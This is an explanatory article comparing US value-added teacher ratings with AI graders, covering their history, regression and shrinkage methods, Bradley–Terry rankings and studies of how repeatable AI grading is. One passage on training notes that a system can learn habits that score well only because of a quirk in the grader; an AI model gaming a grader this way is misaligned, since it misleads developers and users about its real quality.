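# Value-added teacher ratings and their lessons for AI judges in high-stakes evaluation

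## What value-added ratings and AI graders are, and what is decided with them

A value-added score estimates how much one teacher raised students' results on standardised tests. A statistical model predicts each student's result, mainly from that student's earlier results, and compares the prediction with the actual result. A teacher whose students on average beat their predictions gets an above-average score. From about 2010, many US states and school districts used these scores to help decide which teachers to pay more, which to give tenure (a permanent post with protection against dismissal) and which to dismiss.

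An AI grader is a language model that scores, ranks or passes work by another AI system or a person. Researchers also call it an AI judge or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). AI developers use AI graders to compare and train their systems. Schools use them on essays, and employers use them on job applications.

With both value-added ratings and AI graders, people base decisions on a number in place of a quality that is hard to observe, such as good teaching or a useful answer. American teachers, statisticians and courts argued for more than a decade over whether value-added scores were good enough for this use. Many of the same questions apply to AI graders, though some do not apply at all.

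### The idea of value added

Raw test results are a poor guide to teaching, because students start the year with different preparation and go home to different circumstances. Value-added models are an attempt to subtract the effects of these differences. The Congressional Research Service's *Value-Added Modeling for Teacher Effectiveness*, a 2012 briefing for the US Congress, uses the term "teacher effect" for the resulting estimate of the teacher's own contribution to measured achievement, apart from influences such as prior achievement, poverty or disability.

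Suppose a fourth-grade teacher has 25 students whose earlier results predict an average of 60 points in mathematics, but they average 64. The teacher's score is based on those four extra points. The teacher may not have produced all four, since they would also include any effect of a new after-school programme or a quiet room on the day of the test.

A value-added score usually compares a teacher with the average teacher in the district, so even a district full of excellent teachers will have some with below-average scores. The Congressional Research Service points out that the score also cannot show why a teacher is effective or what an ineffective one should change.

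Most teachers do not get a value-added score of their own. Federal law required yearly reading and mathematics tests only in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, which leaves out music teachers, kindergarten teachers and most high school teachers. *Putting Teacher Evaluation Systems on the Map* (Close, Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2020) puts the share of teachers whom a state or district can score at roughly 30 to 40 percent.

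### From Tennessee to most of the country

The method's best-known author, William Sanders, was a statistician at the University of Tennessee who had a doctorate in statistics and quantitative genetics and did much of his work for agricultural researchers. In 1982 he read in a newspaper about Governor Lamar Alexander's plans for merit pay and wrote to him proposing a way to determine who deserved it. Alexander did not use it. Tennessee's Career Ladder, a merit-pay scheme launched in 1984, relied partly on classroom observations and rewarded almost everyone, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026). Sanders's idea came back under the next governor, and in 1993 the state began using the Tennessee Value-Added Assessment System, or TVAAS. Sanders later joined the software company SAS, which sells a version of the system to other states. Dallas began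 work on its own ranking system in 1984.

For years this practice remained local and fairly cautious. Until 2010, Tennessee law allowed student test data in a teacher's evaluation only after three full years of data existed.

Federal incentives expanded the use of value-added ratings. Race to the Top, a competition for education grants with $4.35 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus act, favoured states that measured teachers by their students' results. Its rules, published in November 2009, defined an effective teacher as one whose students' achievement grew at an acceptable rate, such as a grade level in a year, and required evaluations to be based "in significant part" on student growth. No federal programme prescribed value-added modelling by name, but states that had to attribute growth to individual teachers needed a method, and this one already existed. The Department of Education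 also excused states from the targets of the No Child Left Behind Act, which called for every student to be proficient by 2014, if they adopted stricter teacher evaluation.

Tennessee won about $500 million. Its First to the Top Act of January 2010 made evaluations annual, made the results a factor in employment decisions and removed the three-year wait. Nationally, only 15 states linked test scores to teacher reviews in 2009. By 2015, Education Week (2015) reported, 42 states and the District of Columbia required evaluations to consider student growth and achievement. Growth was the key factor in 16 of them, and in 28 states an "ineffective" rating made a teacher eligible for dismissal. These figures come from the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research and advocacy group that favours rigorous evaluation. NCTQ's *State of the States* (2013) called the change a "seismic shift".

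### The retreat after 2015, and what remains

In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which does not require states to base teacher evaluation on test scores (Education Week, 2019). The number of states requiring an objective measure of student growth in teacher evaluations, counting the District of Columbia as a state, fell from 43 in 2015 to 34 in 2019, according to THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo* (2019). It was 30 in NCTQ's *State of the States 2022*. The most recent count, on NCTQ's *Teacher Evaluation* page, implies 29.

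States moved away from test-based teacher ratings in different ways. New York suspended the use of state test scores in December 2015, Education Week (2016) reported. Connecticut, Nevada and Utah still asked for evidence of student learning but barred the use of state tests to provide it, according to Education Week (2017). North Carolina still calculates value-added scores but uses them for coaching. Thomas Tomberlin, a state education official there, told Education Week that teachers had been too worried about being fired to use the data to improve.

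All these counts overstate the use of value-added models, because "student growth" also covers looser measures, such as targets that a teacher and a principal agree on in the autumn and check in the spring. Close and colleagues surveyed state education departments and found that in 2018 only 15 states used or encouraged value-added models statewide, 22 did not, and 10 left the choice to districts. Even the figure of 15 is too high, because it includes student growth percentiles, a simpler method that ranks each student's progress against that of students with similar past scores and makes no other adjustment.

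*Student Growth Models* (Mills, 2025) found that every state still tracks student growth in some form, and nearly half do it mainly with growth percentiles. States use these measures for purposes that include judging schools and finding students who need help, but many no longer tie them to teachers' jobs.

Tennessee kept that link. For a teacher with an individual growth score, the rating on a five-level scale is 35 percent growth, 25 percent other student achievement and 40 percent classroom observation. To earn tenure, a teacher must reach level 4 or 5 in the last two years of a five-year probation. The Tennessee State Board of Education's *Educator Evaluation Policy 5.201* (revised November 2025) says that evaluations "shall be a factor" in decisions on pay, promotion and dismissal. The Tennessee Department of Education reports that 23 school districts used the overall rating to award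 bonuses in 2024–25, and six of those also used it to move teachers up the pay scale. Districts may also let a teacher whose value-added score is 4 or 5 use that score as the entire rating if doing so raises the rating.

Other states differ in how they use student growth. Louisiana scheduled a new evaluation system for statewide use in 2025–26, and the Louisiana Department of Education's *Louisiana Educator Advancement and Development System (LEADS)* page lists a value-added component. Florida requires student performance to make up a third of the rating but lets districts choose whether to measure it by growth or by achievement alone. Texas and Mississippi only list student growth as possible evidence.

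### What an AI grader does

To use an AI grader, someone gives a language model a piece of work and a criterion, such as accuracy or fluency. The model may get one item at a time, two to compare, or a whole list to rank, with or without a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes variants in which several models form a jury, or a person works alongside the model. It also groups the uses within AI research into evaluating performance, improving models, and producing or labelling data.

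AI graders were first used on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. A short program can check an answer that is a single number, but a summary or a piece of advice has to be read, and human readers are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues, quoted by Chehbouni and colleagues, therefore proposed using OpenAI's GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans". A typical case is SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries that people originally rated from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. Researchers now have language models rate the summaries too and check how well the two sets of ratings agree.

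In training, the grader's scores are used as rewards. The system being trained produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No one has to look at the individual scores. The system can then pick up habits that score well only because of a quirk in the grader.

Safety checks work in much the same way, except that the grader judges whether a reply is harmful. Developers try to provoke dangerous answers, which they call red teaming, and somebody has to decide which attempts succeeded. Deciding by hand "suffers from poor scalability", according to Mazeika and colleagues, but an AI grader can sort thousands of replies.

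AI graders assess people's work in the same way, but with different inputs. To mark an essay, the grader takes the essay and the marking scheme and returns a mark, perhaps with comments. To screen job applicants, it takes an application and a job description and returns a score, which an employer uses to decide whom to interview. Of all the uses of AI graders, these two put people in the position most like that of rated teachers, because a wrong grade can keep someone from getting a job or a place on a course.

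Chehbouni and colleagues argue that people have adopted AI graders faster than the evidence justifies. Several of the studies they discuss used ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are much weaker than today's models, so the findings about particular weaknesses may be out of date. Their objection to how researchers validate AI graders is less dated. Researchers have mostly justified these graders by showing that they agree with human ratings, without first showing that the human ratings were sound.

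### Four terms, with one example

In a hypothetical school, fourth-graders learn fractions from a teacher, Ms Reyes, and from a tutoring chatbot. The district gives Ms Reyes a value-added score. The chatbot's developer uses an AI grader to mark the chatbot's written explanations out of ten.

The *construct* is the quality that a score is meant to measure. For Ms Reyes it is effective teaching, and for the chatbot it is an explanation that is correct and useful to a ten-year-old. The test result and the mark out of ten are only proxies for the construct.

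*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would persist in a repeat measurement under other acceptable conditions. For a teacher, that could mean a different class or another edition of the test, and for an AI grader, a second run or reworded instructions. With a reliability of 0.6, 60 percent of the variation would persist and 40 percent would be noise.

*Bias* is error that pushes the scores of some people, classes or systems consistently in one direction. If many of Ms Reyes's students have private tutors and the model has no data on tutoring, her score is too high every year. If the grader favours length, it gives wordy explanations extra marks every time. Averaging a hundred runs of that grader reduces random error but does not remove the bias.

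*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Both scores could be repeatable and treat everyone alike but still lack validity. The test might contain only drill questions, so that Ms Reyes gets no credit for students who understand what a fraction is. The grader might give a high score to smooth prose and miss an error in the arithmetic. Evidence for validity includes agreement with other measures of the same quality and success in predicting later outcomes. Validity also depends on how the score is used. A score good enough for choosing which classrooms to visit may be far from adequate for dismissing someone.

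### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

Value-added ratings and AI graders are most alike in why people wanted them. Before the reforms of 2010, principals who observed teachers rated nearly all of them satisfactory, and reformers wanted a more objective measure. Human raters of AI output are costly and often disagree about what they are rating. In both fields, a cheap, uniform score seemed to offer a way around unsatisfactory human judgement, and people began using it while researchers were still working out what it measured.

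The two scores rest on different evidence, however. A value-added model estimates a teacher's effect from students' results, without any observation of teaching, so it depends on a guess about how the same students would have done with another teacher. An AI grader assesses the work directly. The hardest dispute about teacher ratings is whether the model has separated the teacher's effect from the effects of home, school and classmates. This problem has no direct counterpart when the question is whether one answer is correct, but a similar one arises when the grade is used to judge whoever produced the work. An application letter, for example, is weak evidence of who will do a job well, which is what an employer wants to know. A developer who treats a benchmark average as a sign of how a system will behave elsewhere is also drawing a conclusion that goes beyond what the grader assessed.

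Measurements are far easier to repeat with AI graders than with teachers. A developer can run a grader on the same answer a hundred times in an afternoon, reword the instructions or swap in a different model. Nobody can give Ms Reyes the same class and the same year again, and getting more data on her means waiting while she, her students and the tests all change. Reliability is therefore much easier to study for AI graders, which may be one reason researchers have examined it more than validity, an imbalance Chehbouni and colleagues complain about. This speed has a drawback in training, because a system can receive thousands of grades in the time a teacher waits for one and so has many more chances to hit on whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

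Finally, a teacher can lose a salary or a career over an unfair rating, while an AI system has no job or legal rights to lose. An unfair grade for an AI system instead harms the developer who picks a worse system because of it, and the people who use that system. Close and colleagues counted 15 lawsuits over value-added ratings, brought by teachers and their allies in seven states, including one over dismissals in Houston. A tenured public school teacher has a constitutional right to notice, reasons and a meaningful hearing before the state takes the job away. This history is relevant to AI graders mainly when they judge a person's essay or application, and even then the constitutional right binds public bodies but generally not private employers.

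## How each kind of score is computed

Analysts compute value-added scores with a regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others. They fit the regression to a whole state or district at once, so nobody can calculate a teacher's score from her own class alone. An AI grader may need only an instruction and one answer to give a verdict. But when developers use its verdicts to rank AI systems, each system's score also depends on the other systems in the ranking.

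### The prediction and the teacher effect

Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, a review of the research, write the standard model as a single equation. In words, it is:

this year's score = β₀ + β₁ × last year's score + β₂ × student controls + β₃ × class and school controls + teacher effect + error

The βs are weights, fitted to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores. Student controls are facts about each student, such as poverty, disability or still learning English, and class controls are usually class averages of the same facts. The teacher effect is the value-added score, a single number that applies to all of a teacher's students. The error is the part of each student's score that the other terms don't explain.

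The South Carolina Department of Education's *South Carolina Teacher Value-Added Technical Report* (2025) gives the weights for a model in current use. The state first rescales the test results so that the average is zero and the standard deviation, a student's typical distance from the average, is one. In fourth-grade mathematics, last year's mathematics score has a weight of 0.787 and last year's English score a weight of 0.063. Economic disadvantage lowers a student's predicted score by 0.067. Earlier achievement therefore contributes most to the prediction, and Koedel and colleagues found the same across the research. A simpler "gain-score" version fixes β₁, the weight on the earlier score, at one, and so expects every student to keep the same lead or deficit. Most researchers and school systems instead estimate the weight from the data, usually getting a value between 0.6 and 0.8.

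Analysts can estimate the equation in one step or two. In the one-step method, they estimate the weights and the teacher effects together. In the two-step method, they first predict scores without a teacher term, then average each teacher's residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores.

The choice matters if, say, stronger teachers tend to work in richer schools. The two-step version has no teacher term in its first step, so it attributes some of those teachers' effect to family income and corrects too much for income. The one-step version can correct too little, because its weights on the controls may be too small. In the one direct comparison that Koedel and colleagues report, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. They add that even with a correlation this high, a small share of teachers get a substantively different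 rating.

South Carolina uses a mixture of methods. Its first regression includes a term for every classroom and estimates the weights on each student's own past scores and background. It cannot estimate weights for class averages, because every student in a classroom has the same averages and the classroom term absorbs them. A second regression estimates those weights. For each classroom, the state then averages the part of students' scores that these weights do not explain. When teachers share students, the state divides the credit by share of instruction, so 12 students whom a teacher teaches 75 percent of the time count as nine.

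### Shrinkage, and Houston's five bands

Suppose Ms Reyes has 25 students, one of whom scored 0.5 last year. With a weight of 0.8 on last year's score and no other controls, the prediction for this year is 0.4. The student scores 0.1, so the residual is −0.3. The average residual over the whole class is −0.31, which is Ms Reyes's raw effect.

With only 25 students, some of that shortfall could be chance. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.75, the standard error of the class average is 0.75 ÷ √25, or 0.15. Shrinkage uses this figure to decide how far to trust the raw effect:

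weight = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

shrunken effect = weight × raw effect + (1 − weight) × average teacher effect

The error variance is the square of the standard error. The true variance is the square of the standard deviation of teachers' real effects. If that standard deviation is also 0.15, both variances are 0.0225 and the weight is 0.5. The average teacher effect is zero, so Ms Reyes's shrunken effect is half her raw effect, or −0.155. With 100 students and the same raw effect, her standard error would be 0.075, the weight would be 0.8, and her shrunken effect would be −0.248.

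Analysts estimate the true spread by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of all the raw effects and taking the square root. In South Carolina's fourth-grade mathematics scores, the subtraction is 0.058 − 0.010 = 0.048, which gives a true spread of about 0.22. Across grades 4 to 8, the South Carolina Department of Education puts the spread at 0.137 to 0.218 in mathematics and 0.097 to 0.139 in English. Noise therefore makes up more of an English score, and shrinkage pulls it further towards the average. These calculations count only the noise from individual students within one year, so they don't measure how well a score holds up the following year.

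Without shrinkage, teachers with few students would appear too often at the top and bottom of the list, because a few lucky or unlucky results can dominate a small class. Shrinkage deliberately biases scores toward the average, so an excellent teacher with a small class gets a score closer to average than the teaching deserves.

Houston's school district, which used SAS's system from 2011 to 2015, dealt with noise differently. It sorted teachers by the ratio of the effect to its standard error. SAS's own name for this ratio is a growth index, as in SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling*. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the ruling in the Houston teachers' lawsuit, sets out the five bands:

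| Effect ÷ standard error | Houston's rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Ms Reyes's ratio is −0.31 ÷ 0.15 = −2.07, which puts her in the lowest band. With a raw effect of −0.29, her ratio would be −1.93 and she would be in the next band up. That difference of 0.02 in raw effect is less than a seventh of her standard error. The teachers' expert witness similarly said that ratios of −2.01 and −1.99 did not differ meaningfully.

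The ratio also combines the size of a shortfall with the certainty that there is one. A colleague with 100 students and a raw effect of only −0.16 would have a ratio of −2.13 and be rated "well below", while Ms Reyes, with a raw effect of −0.29, would be rated "below". The ratio also depends on the order of the steps. If the district divided Ms Reyes's shrunken effect of −0.155 by the standard error that South Carolina's formula gives for shrunken effects, here 0.106, her ratio would be −1.46 and she would leave the lowest band.

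Texas uses SAS's predictions differently when it checks the growth data that districts submit for a teacher bonus programme. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024) describes the measure as the percentage of a teacher's student scores that reach or exceed the prediction. A teacher with 48 such scores out of 60 gets 80 percent. A student who misses the prediction by one point counts the same as one who misses it by fifty.

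### Where error enters a value-added score

Noise in last year's test scores leads the model to give them too little weight. It therefore predicts scores that are too high for students who started low, and their teachers look worse than they should. South Carolina's correction for this assumes that its tests have a reliability of 0.94. If the true reliability is different, the correction will be too large or too small.

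Class lists are another source of error. If a school links a student to the wrong teacher, that student's residual goes into the wrong average. South Carolina lets districts check and change the lists before the state calculates any scores.

The next step is to decide which results count. In Texas, SAS generally requires three earlier scores for each student, or two in fourth grade, and at least five full-time-equivalent students for each teacher. It removes retests and raw scores of zero. It also removes results that look inconsistent with a student's other scores, but requires stronger evidence to remove a high result than a low one. These rules can change a teacher's score even if the teaching stays the same, though there are sensible reasons for them. A very unusual score, for example, may be a recording error.

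The teacher effect can also include outside influences. Koedel and colleagues give the example of parents who respond to a child's teacher by helping more or less at home. No district records this, so the effect includes it. The same happens if schools assign students to teachers in ways that the controls miss.

Finally, the calculation can go wrong. The Houston court mentioned data-entry mistakes and faults in the code. The district admitted it did not check the scores it received from SAS, and SAS kept its software secret.

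### What an AI grader returns

The user of an AI grader first writes an instruction, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes one for grading AI-produced business documents in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The grader must use only evidence in the submitted files, pass an item only if the work meets the criterion, and give no partial credit. It never receives the sources that a document cites, so it must check that citations are present, specific and well formed, not whether the sources support the claims. A grader that follows the instruction perfectly could therefore pass a convincing citation to a source that doesn't support the claim.

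The simplest output is a score for one answer, often from 1 to 10. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected such scores from two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers to 29 questions, and the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4. Scores this close to the maximum left little room to show that one answer was better. A score such as 9 also has no fixed meaning unless the rubric specifies what earns it.

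If a reference answer exists, the grader only has to decide whether the submitted answer matches it. Artificial Analysis uses this method for the short answers in HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions.

A checklist breaks the grading of a longer answer into yes-or-no questions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims, and so knew the correct verdict on every claim in advance. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. One answer, on how a refrigerator works, contained five of its ten claims. The grader ticked those five, but it also ticked a claim about an expansion valve when the answer mentioned expansion but no valve, so the answer scored six instead of five.

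That mistake was typical of the grader, which accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Because these errors did not cancel out, the average answer scored 0.46 points too high. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of them.

Zhu also had to decide how to treat 30 answers for which the grader's output did not contain ten readable verdicts. As with SAS's rules for student scores, this decision about missing data changed the result. With those answers left out and a pass mark of five, the grader made the right pass-or-fail decision 92.8 percent of the time. Counting each unreadable output as a fail lowered this to 85.2 percent.

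The rule for combining a grader's verdicts can also affect the score. A user can count the criteria an answer meets or require it to meet all of them. For GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis requires an answer to meet every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. If a grader wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in a hundred, independently each time, it would fail about 12 percent of flawless answers, since 0.99¹³ is roughly 0.88. Wrong acceptances matter less under this rule when an answer has several faults, because the answer passes only if the grader misses all of them.

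In the last common format, the user asks the grader which of two answers is better. The answers are usually shown in random order because some graders favor the first one. This format avoids the problem of what a 9 means, but it doesn't record the margin, so a near-tie counts the same as a clear win. Yagubyan's graders gave the paired answers scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, yet still picked winners. Some of these choices changed when Yagubyan repeated the question.

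### From many choices to a ranking

To rank systems from such choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each system i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats system j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The probability is 50 percent when the strengths are equal, 75 percent when the gap between them is 1.1, and 90 percent when the gap is 2.2.

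Suppose an AI grader prefers chatbot A to chatbot B on 15 of 20 questions, and B to chatbot C on 15 of 20. Both gaps in strength are about 1.1. If C's strength is set at zero, B's is 1.1 and A's is 2.2, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90 percent of the time, though nobody has compared them. This prediction rests on the assumption that one number can describe each chatbot. If C were good at exactly the things A does badly, the prediction would be wrong.

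With more systems and more comparisons, the strengths will rarely fit every result exactly. The software computes the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. At those values, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Surprising results therefore affect the estimates most. If a system has a 95 percent chance of winning, a win puts it 0.05 above expectation and a loss puts it 0.95 below, so one loss offsets 19 wins.

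Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of AI answers. They found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first. In those two votes, the second-place model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a similar set of 49,938 verdicts from an AI grader, removing nine changed the leader. These figures show how little evidence separated first place from second. They do not show what random mistakes would do, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes to remove.

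Ranking also requires some less visible choices. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, although it could also drop ties. It then rescales the strengths and shifts them so that one reference model scores 1,114. The shift is necessary because the formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. Many leaderboards call the result an Elo score, after the chess rating system, even when they compute it with Bradley–Terry. Unlike Bradley–Terry, the original Elo method has settings that the user must choose, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that rankings depended heavily on them.

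The basic formula also weights every grader's verdict equally. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that this can bias a ranking when some AI graders are less reliable than others, and that more data can then make the result "more confidently wrong". They estimate each grader's reliability along with the strengths. On one of its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis uses a variant with a term for the grader's quality. It also draws each verdict there from a panel of three models by different developers, to limit the effect of any grader's preference for its own family of models.

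A published ranking can still look more precise than it is. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks AI systems on professional tasks. Its top three in November 2026 scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of 25 to 27 points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance.

### Why one wrong entry can move everyone's score

A checklist mark does not depend on the marks other answers receive. If the grader wrongly ticks the expansion valve, the error changes only that answer's score and any average that includes it. Value-added scores and Bradley–Terry strengths are relative, so one error can change other scores too.

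In SAS's Texas model, expected growth is the growth achieved that year by students of the state's average teacher. For example, if five teachers' classes differ from their predictions by +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 points, the average difference is zero, so these are also the teachers' scores. If a clerical error then adds five points to the first teacher's class average, the overall average difference rises to 1, and the other four teachers each lose a point even though their own students' results haven't changed. The error can also change the regression weights, and therefore every student's prediction.

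Among thousands of teachers, one such error would shift the others' scores very slightly. Even a shift that small could matter in Houston, because the district sorted teachers into bands using scores calculated to two decimal places. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher could not be sure of one score without checking the data behind all of them. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

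The same thing happens with the three chatbots. Suppose the grader gets one comparison between B and C wrong, so that B wins 14 times instead of 15. The gap between B and C shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. With C still fixed at zero, A's score drops from 2.20 to 1.95, although every verdict on A's answers is the same as before. If B were the reference instead, A's score would stay the same and C's would rise. It is therefore hard to tell from one system's score alone which system's results have changed.

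AI developers can refit a ranking far more cheaply than Houston could rerun its analysis, but refitting keeps changing the published scores. For its main index, Artificial Analysis freezes a system's score on one pairwise benchmark when it adds the system. Later verdicts don't change that score, but any mistake in the earlier ones stays in it until the company refits the scores. When the company later changed the benchmark's formula, the scores shifted even though no system had done any new work, but the order stayed largely the same.

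## Testing whether the score repeats

The most basic check on a score is to measure again and see how much it changes. A teacher's next score comes from a new class and a new test. Someone testing an AI grader can choose to rerun it unchanged or to change the wording of the instruction, the grading model or the model's version. How repeatable the grader looks depends heavily on that choice.

### How far teachers' scores moved

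Researchers usually measure the stability of value-added scores by correlating one year's scores with the next year's. Koedel and colleagues found published correlations from 0.18 to 0.64. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. In three studies, models without separate terms for schools or students gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.64. Models with a term for every school gave 0.18 to 0.33, and one with a term for every student gave 0.29.

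A model with a term for each school compares teachers mostly with colleagues in the same building. That leaves fewer differences to measure, so noise makes up more of each score. But the more stable model is not necessarily better. If something about a school raises all its teachers' scores every year, a model without school terms repeats that error, which raises its year-to-year correlation.

Loeb and Candelaria (2012), in *How Stable Are Value-Added Estimates Across Years, Subjects and Student Groups?*, reproduce a table that shows what such correlations mean for individual teachers. It ranks 941 teachers into fifths in two successive years. Of the teachers in the top fifth in the first year, 50 percent stayed there and 8 percent fell to the bottom fifth. Of those in the bottom fifth, 43 percent stayed there and 28 percent moved to the middle fifth or higher. By chance alone, 20 percent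 would have stayed in each group. These figures come from a model without school or student terms, which gives more stable scores than models that include them.

Some of this movement is real, because a teacher can have a better or worse year. Koedel and colleagues point out that ordinary school data cannot separate a real but temporary change from measurement error. Separating them would take something like several tests of the same material on different days. In one study that Loeb and Candelaria describe, researchers came closer by splitting students at random into two groups and scoring each teacher on both. The two scores correlated at only 0.7 in mathematics and 0.6 in reading. Because the groups were random, most of the disagreement must be noise, although a score from a full set of students would be somewhat steadier.

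In a 2010 simulation study for the US Department of Education, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated how often this kind of noise would lead a district to make mistakes if it used value-added scores to pick out teachers who differed from the average. With three years of data, the district would wrongly pick out about one in four teachers who were truly average, and would miss about one in four teachers whose real effect differed from the average by three to four months of student learning. With one year of data, both rates rose to about 35 percent. A stricter threshold would lower the first rate and raise the second.

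New York City's ratings show how uncertain one teacher's rating could be. In February 2012 the city released percentile ranks for about 18,000 teachers. The margins of error averaged 35 percentile points in mathematics and 53 in English.

### One year as a guide to a career

Defenders of value-added scores reply that the year-to-year correlation is the wrong figure for many decisions. Tenure decisions, for example, depend on how a teacher will do over a whole career, not just the next year. The economist Thomas Kane, who has co-written several of the main studies supporting the scores, makes this argument in *Climate Change and Value-Added*, published in Education Next. Kane says that year-to-year correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 imply correlations of 0.60 to 0.77 between a teacher's score in one year and their career average.

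The second pair of figures is higher because two single-year scores both contain noise, while most of the noise averages out over a career. If a teacher's true effect stays the same, the correlation between a single year's score and the career average is the square root of the year-to-year correlation. The square roots of 0.35 and 0.60 are 0.59 and 0.77.

Kane and a colleague, Douglas Staiger, also followed teachers over many years in three districts. Of those in the bottom quarter in a single year, 55 to 65 percent were in the bottom quarter over their careers. One bad score is therefore real evidence, but 13 to 18 percent of these teachers were in the top half over their careers. Kane concludes that the scores deserve some, but not all, of the weight in deciding whether to keep a teacher.

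A second defence is that performance measures in other jobs are about as unstable. Koedel and colleagues list salespeople, securities analysts, sewing-machine operators and baseball players. Kane adds that a single classroom observation by a trained rater has a reliability of about 0.4, so replacing value-added scores with one visit from a principal would not make evaluations more stable. These comparisons show that the scores are not unusually unstable, but they don't show how much harm a wrong decision does. Koedel and colleagues say it is unclear in theory whether acting on imperfect data does more harm in teaching than in other jobs.

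The standard remedy is to average several years. If one year's score has reliability r, the average of n years has:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one year of data gives a reliability of 0.40, two years give 0.57 and three years give 0.67 (1.20 ÷ 1.80). The two-year figure is close to a result Loeb and Candelaria report from one study, where the correlation rose from 0.4 with one year of data to 0.6 with two.

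The formula assumes that a teacher's true effect does not change, but over long periods it does, because teachers improve, tire or change grade. Older scores therefore describe them less well. By the formula, six years of data should give a reliability of 0.80, but research that both reviews cite found little extra predictive power beyond two or three years. Averaging also takes time, and a district cannot wait three years for data on a first-year teacher. Loeb and Candelaria conclude that the scores suit relatively low-stakes decisions that a school can reconsider when new data arrive.

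### Running the same AI grader again

A language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word and so return the same verdict every time. Developers also "pin" a grader, which means keeping it on one version. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether these two precautions are enough to make verdicts repeat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models from Anthropic each graded the answers of ten AI systems ten times, on three benchmarks.

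The AI judges did not always give the same verdict twice. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13 percent of verdicts and two runs of Gemini on 4.9 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 5 to 10 percent, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects the cause is that cloud services process many requests together, which can change tiny rounding errors in the calculation, but did not test this. The disagreements were concentrated in close cases. Among the verdicts that Gemini changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

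Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found much more variation with an older grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The grader compared two systems' answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, again at temperature zero. In three identical runs, one system's overall score was 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yet the result for a prompt (win, tie or loss) differed between two runs on an average of 21.2 percent of the prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one system and 49 towards the other.

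The two systems in Yorke's test were almost evenly matched, which probably explains part of the high rate. Repeating the grading changed 43 percent of results where a separate run had ended in a tie, compared with about 5 percent where that run had shown a clear preference.

This cancelling of errors helps a developer who needs one average for a whole benchmark, but not a student or job applicant who gets a single verdict. Even the average can be too noisy to rank systems that score close together. Yorke's three identical runs ranked the same system 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's top one, top three and top five systems were the same in every run, while the top three or top five from the two Claude Sonnet models differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

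Yagubyan calculated how many repeated verdicts it takes to decide a close case. On average, 13.6 percent of 50 verdicts went against the majority. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts was enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95 percent probability. The study used only 29 questions and two small, older graders, so the figure of 11 is not a general rule.

### Changing the wording, the grader or the version

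Rewording an instruction can change more verdicts than a rerun does, so Yorke compared the two. One set of instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out some of the usual guidance. It gave a different result from the default instructions on 41.6 percent of prompts. Reruns of the two sets would account for 13.4 points of that on average, which leaves 28.2 points for the change of instructions. Most of the changed results became ties. Another set, which told the grader to put accuracy first, changed the result on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than reruns did, though the overall score moved by only half a point.

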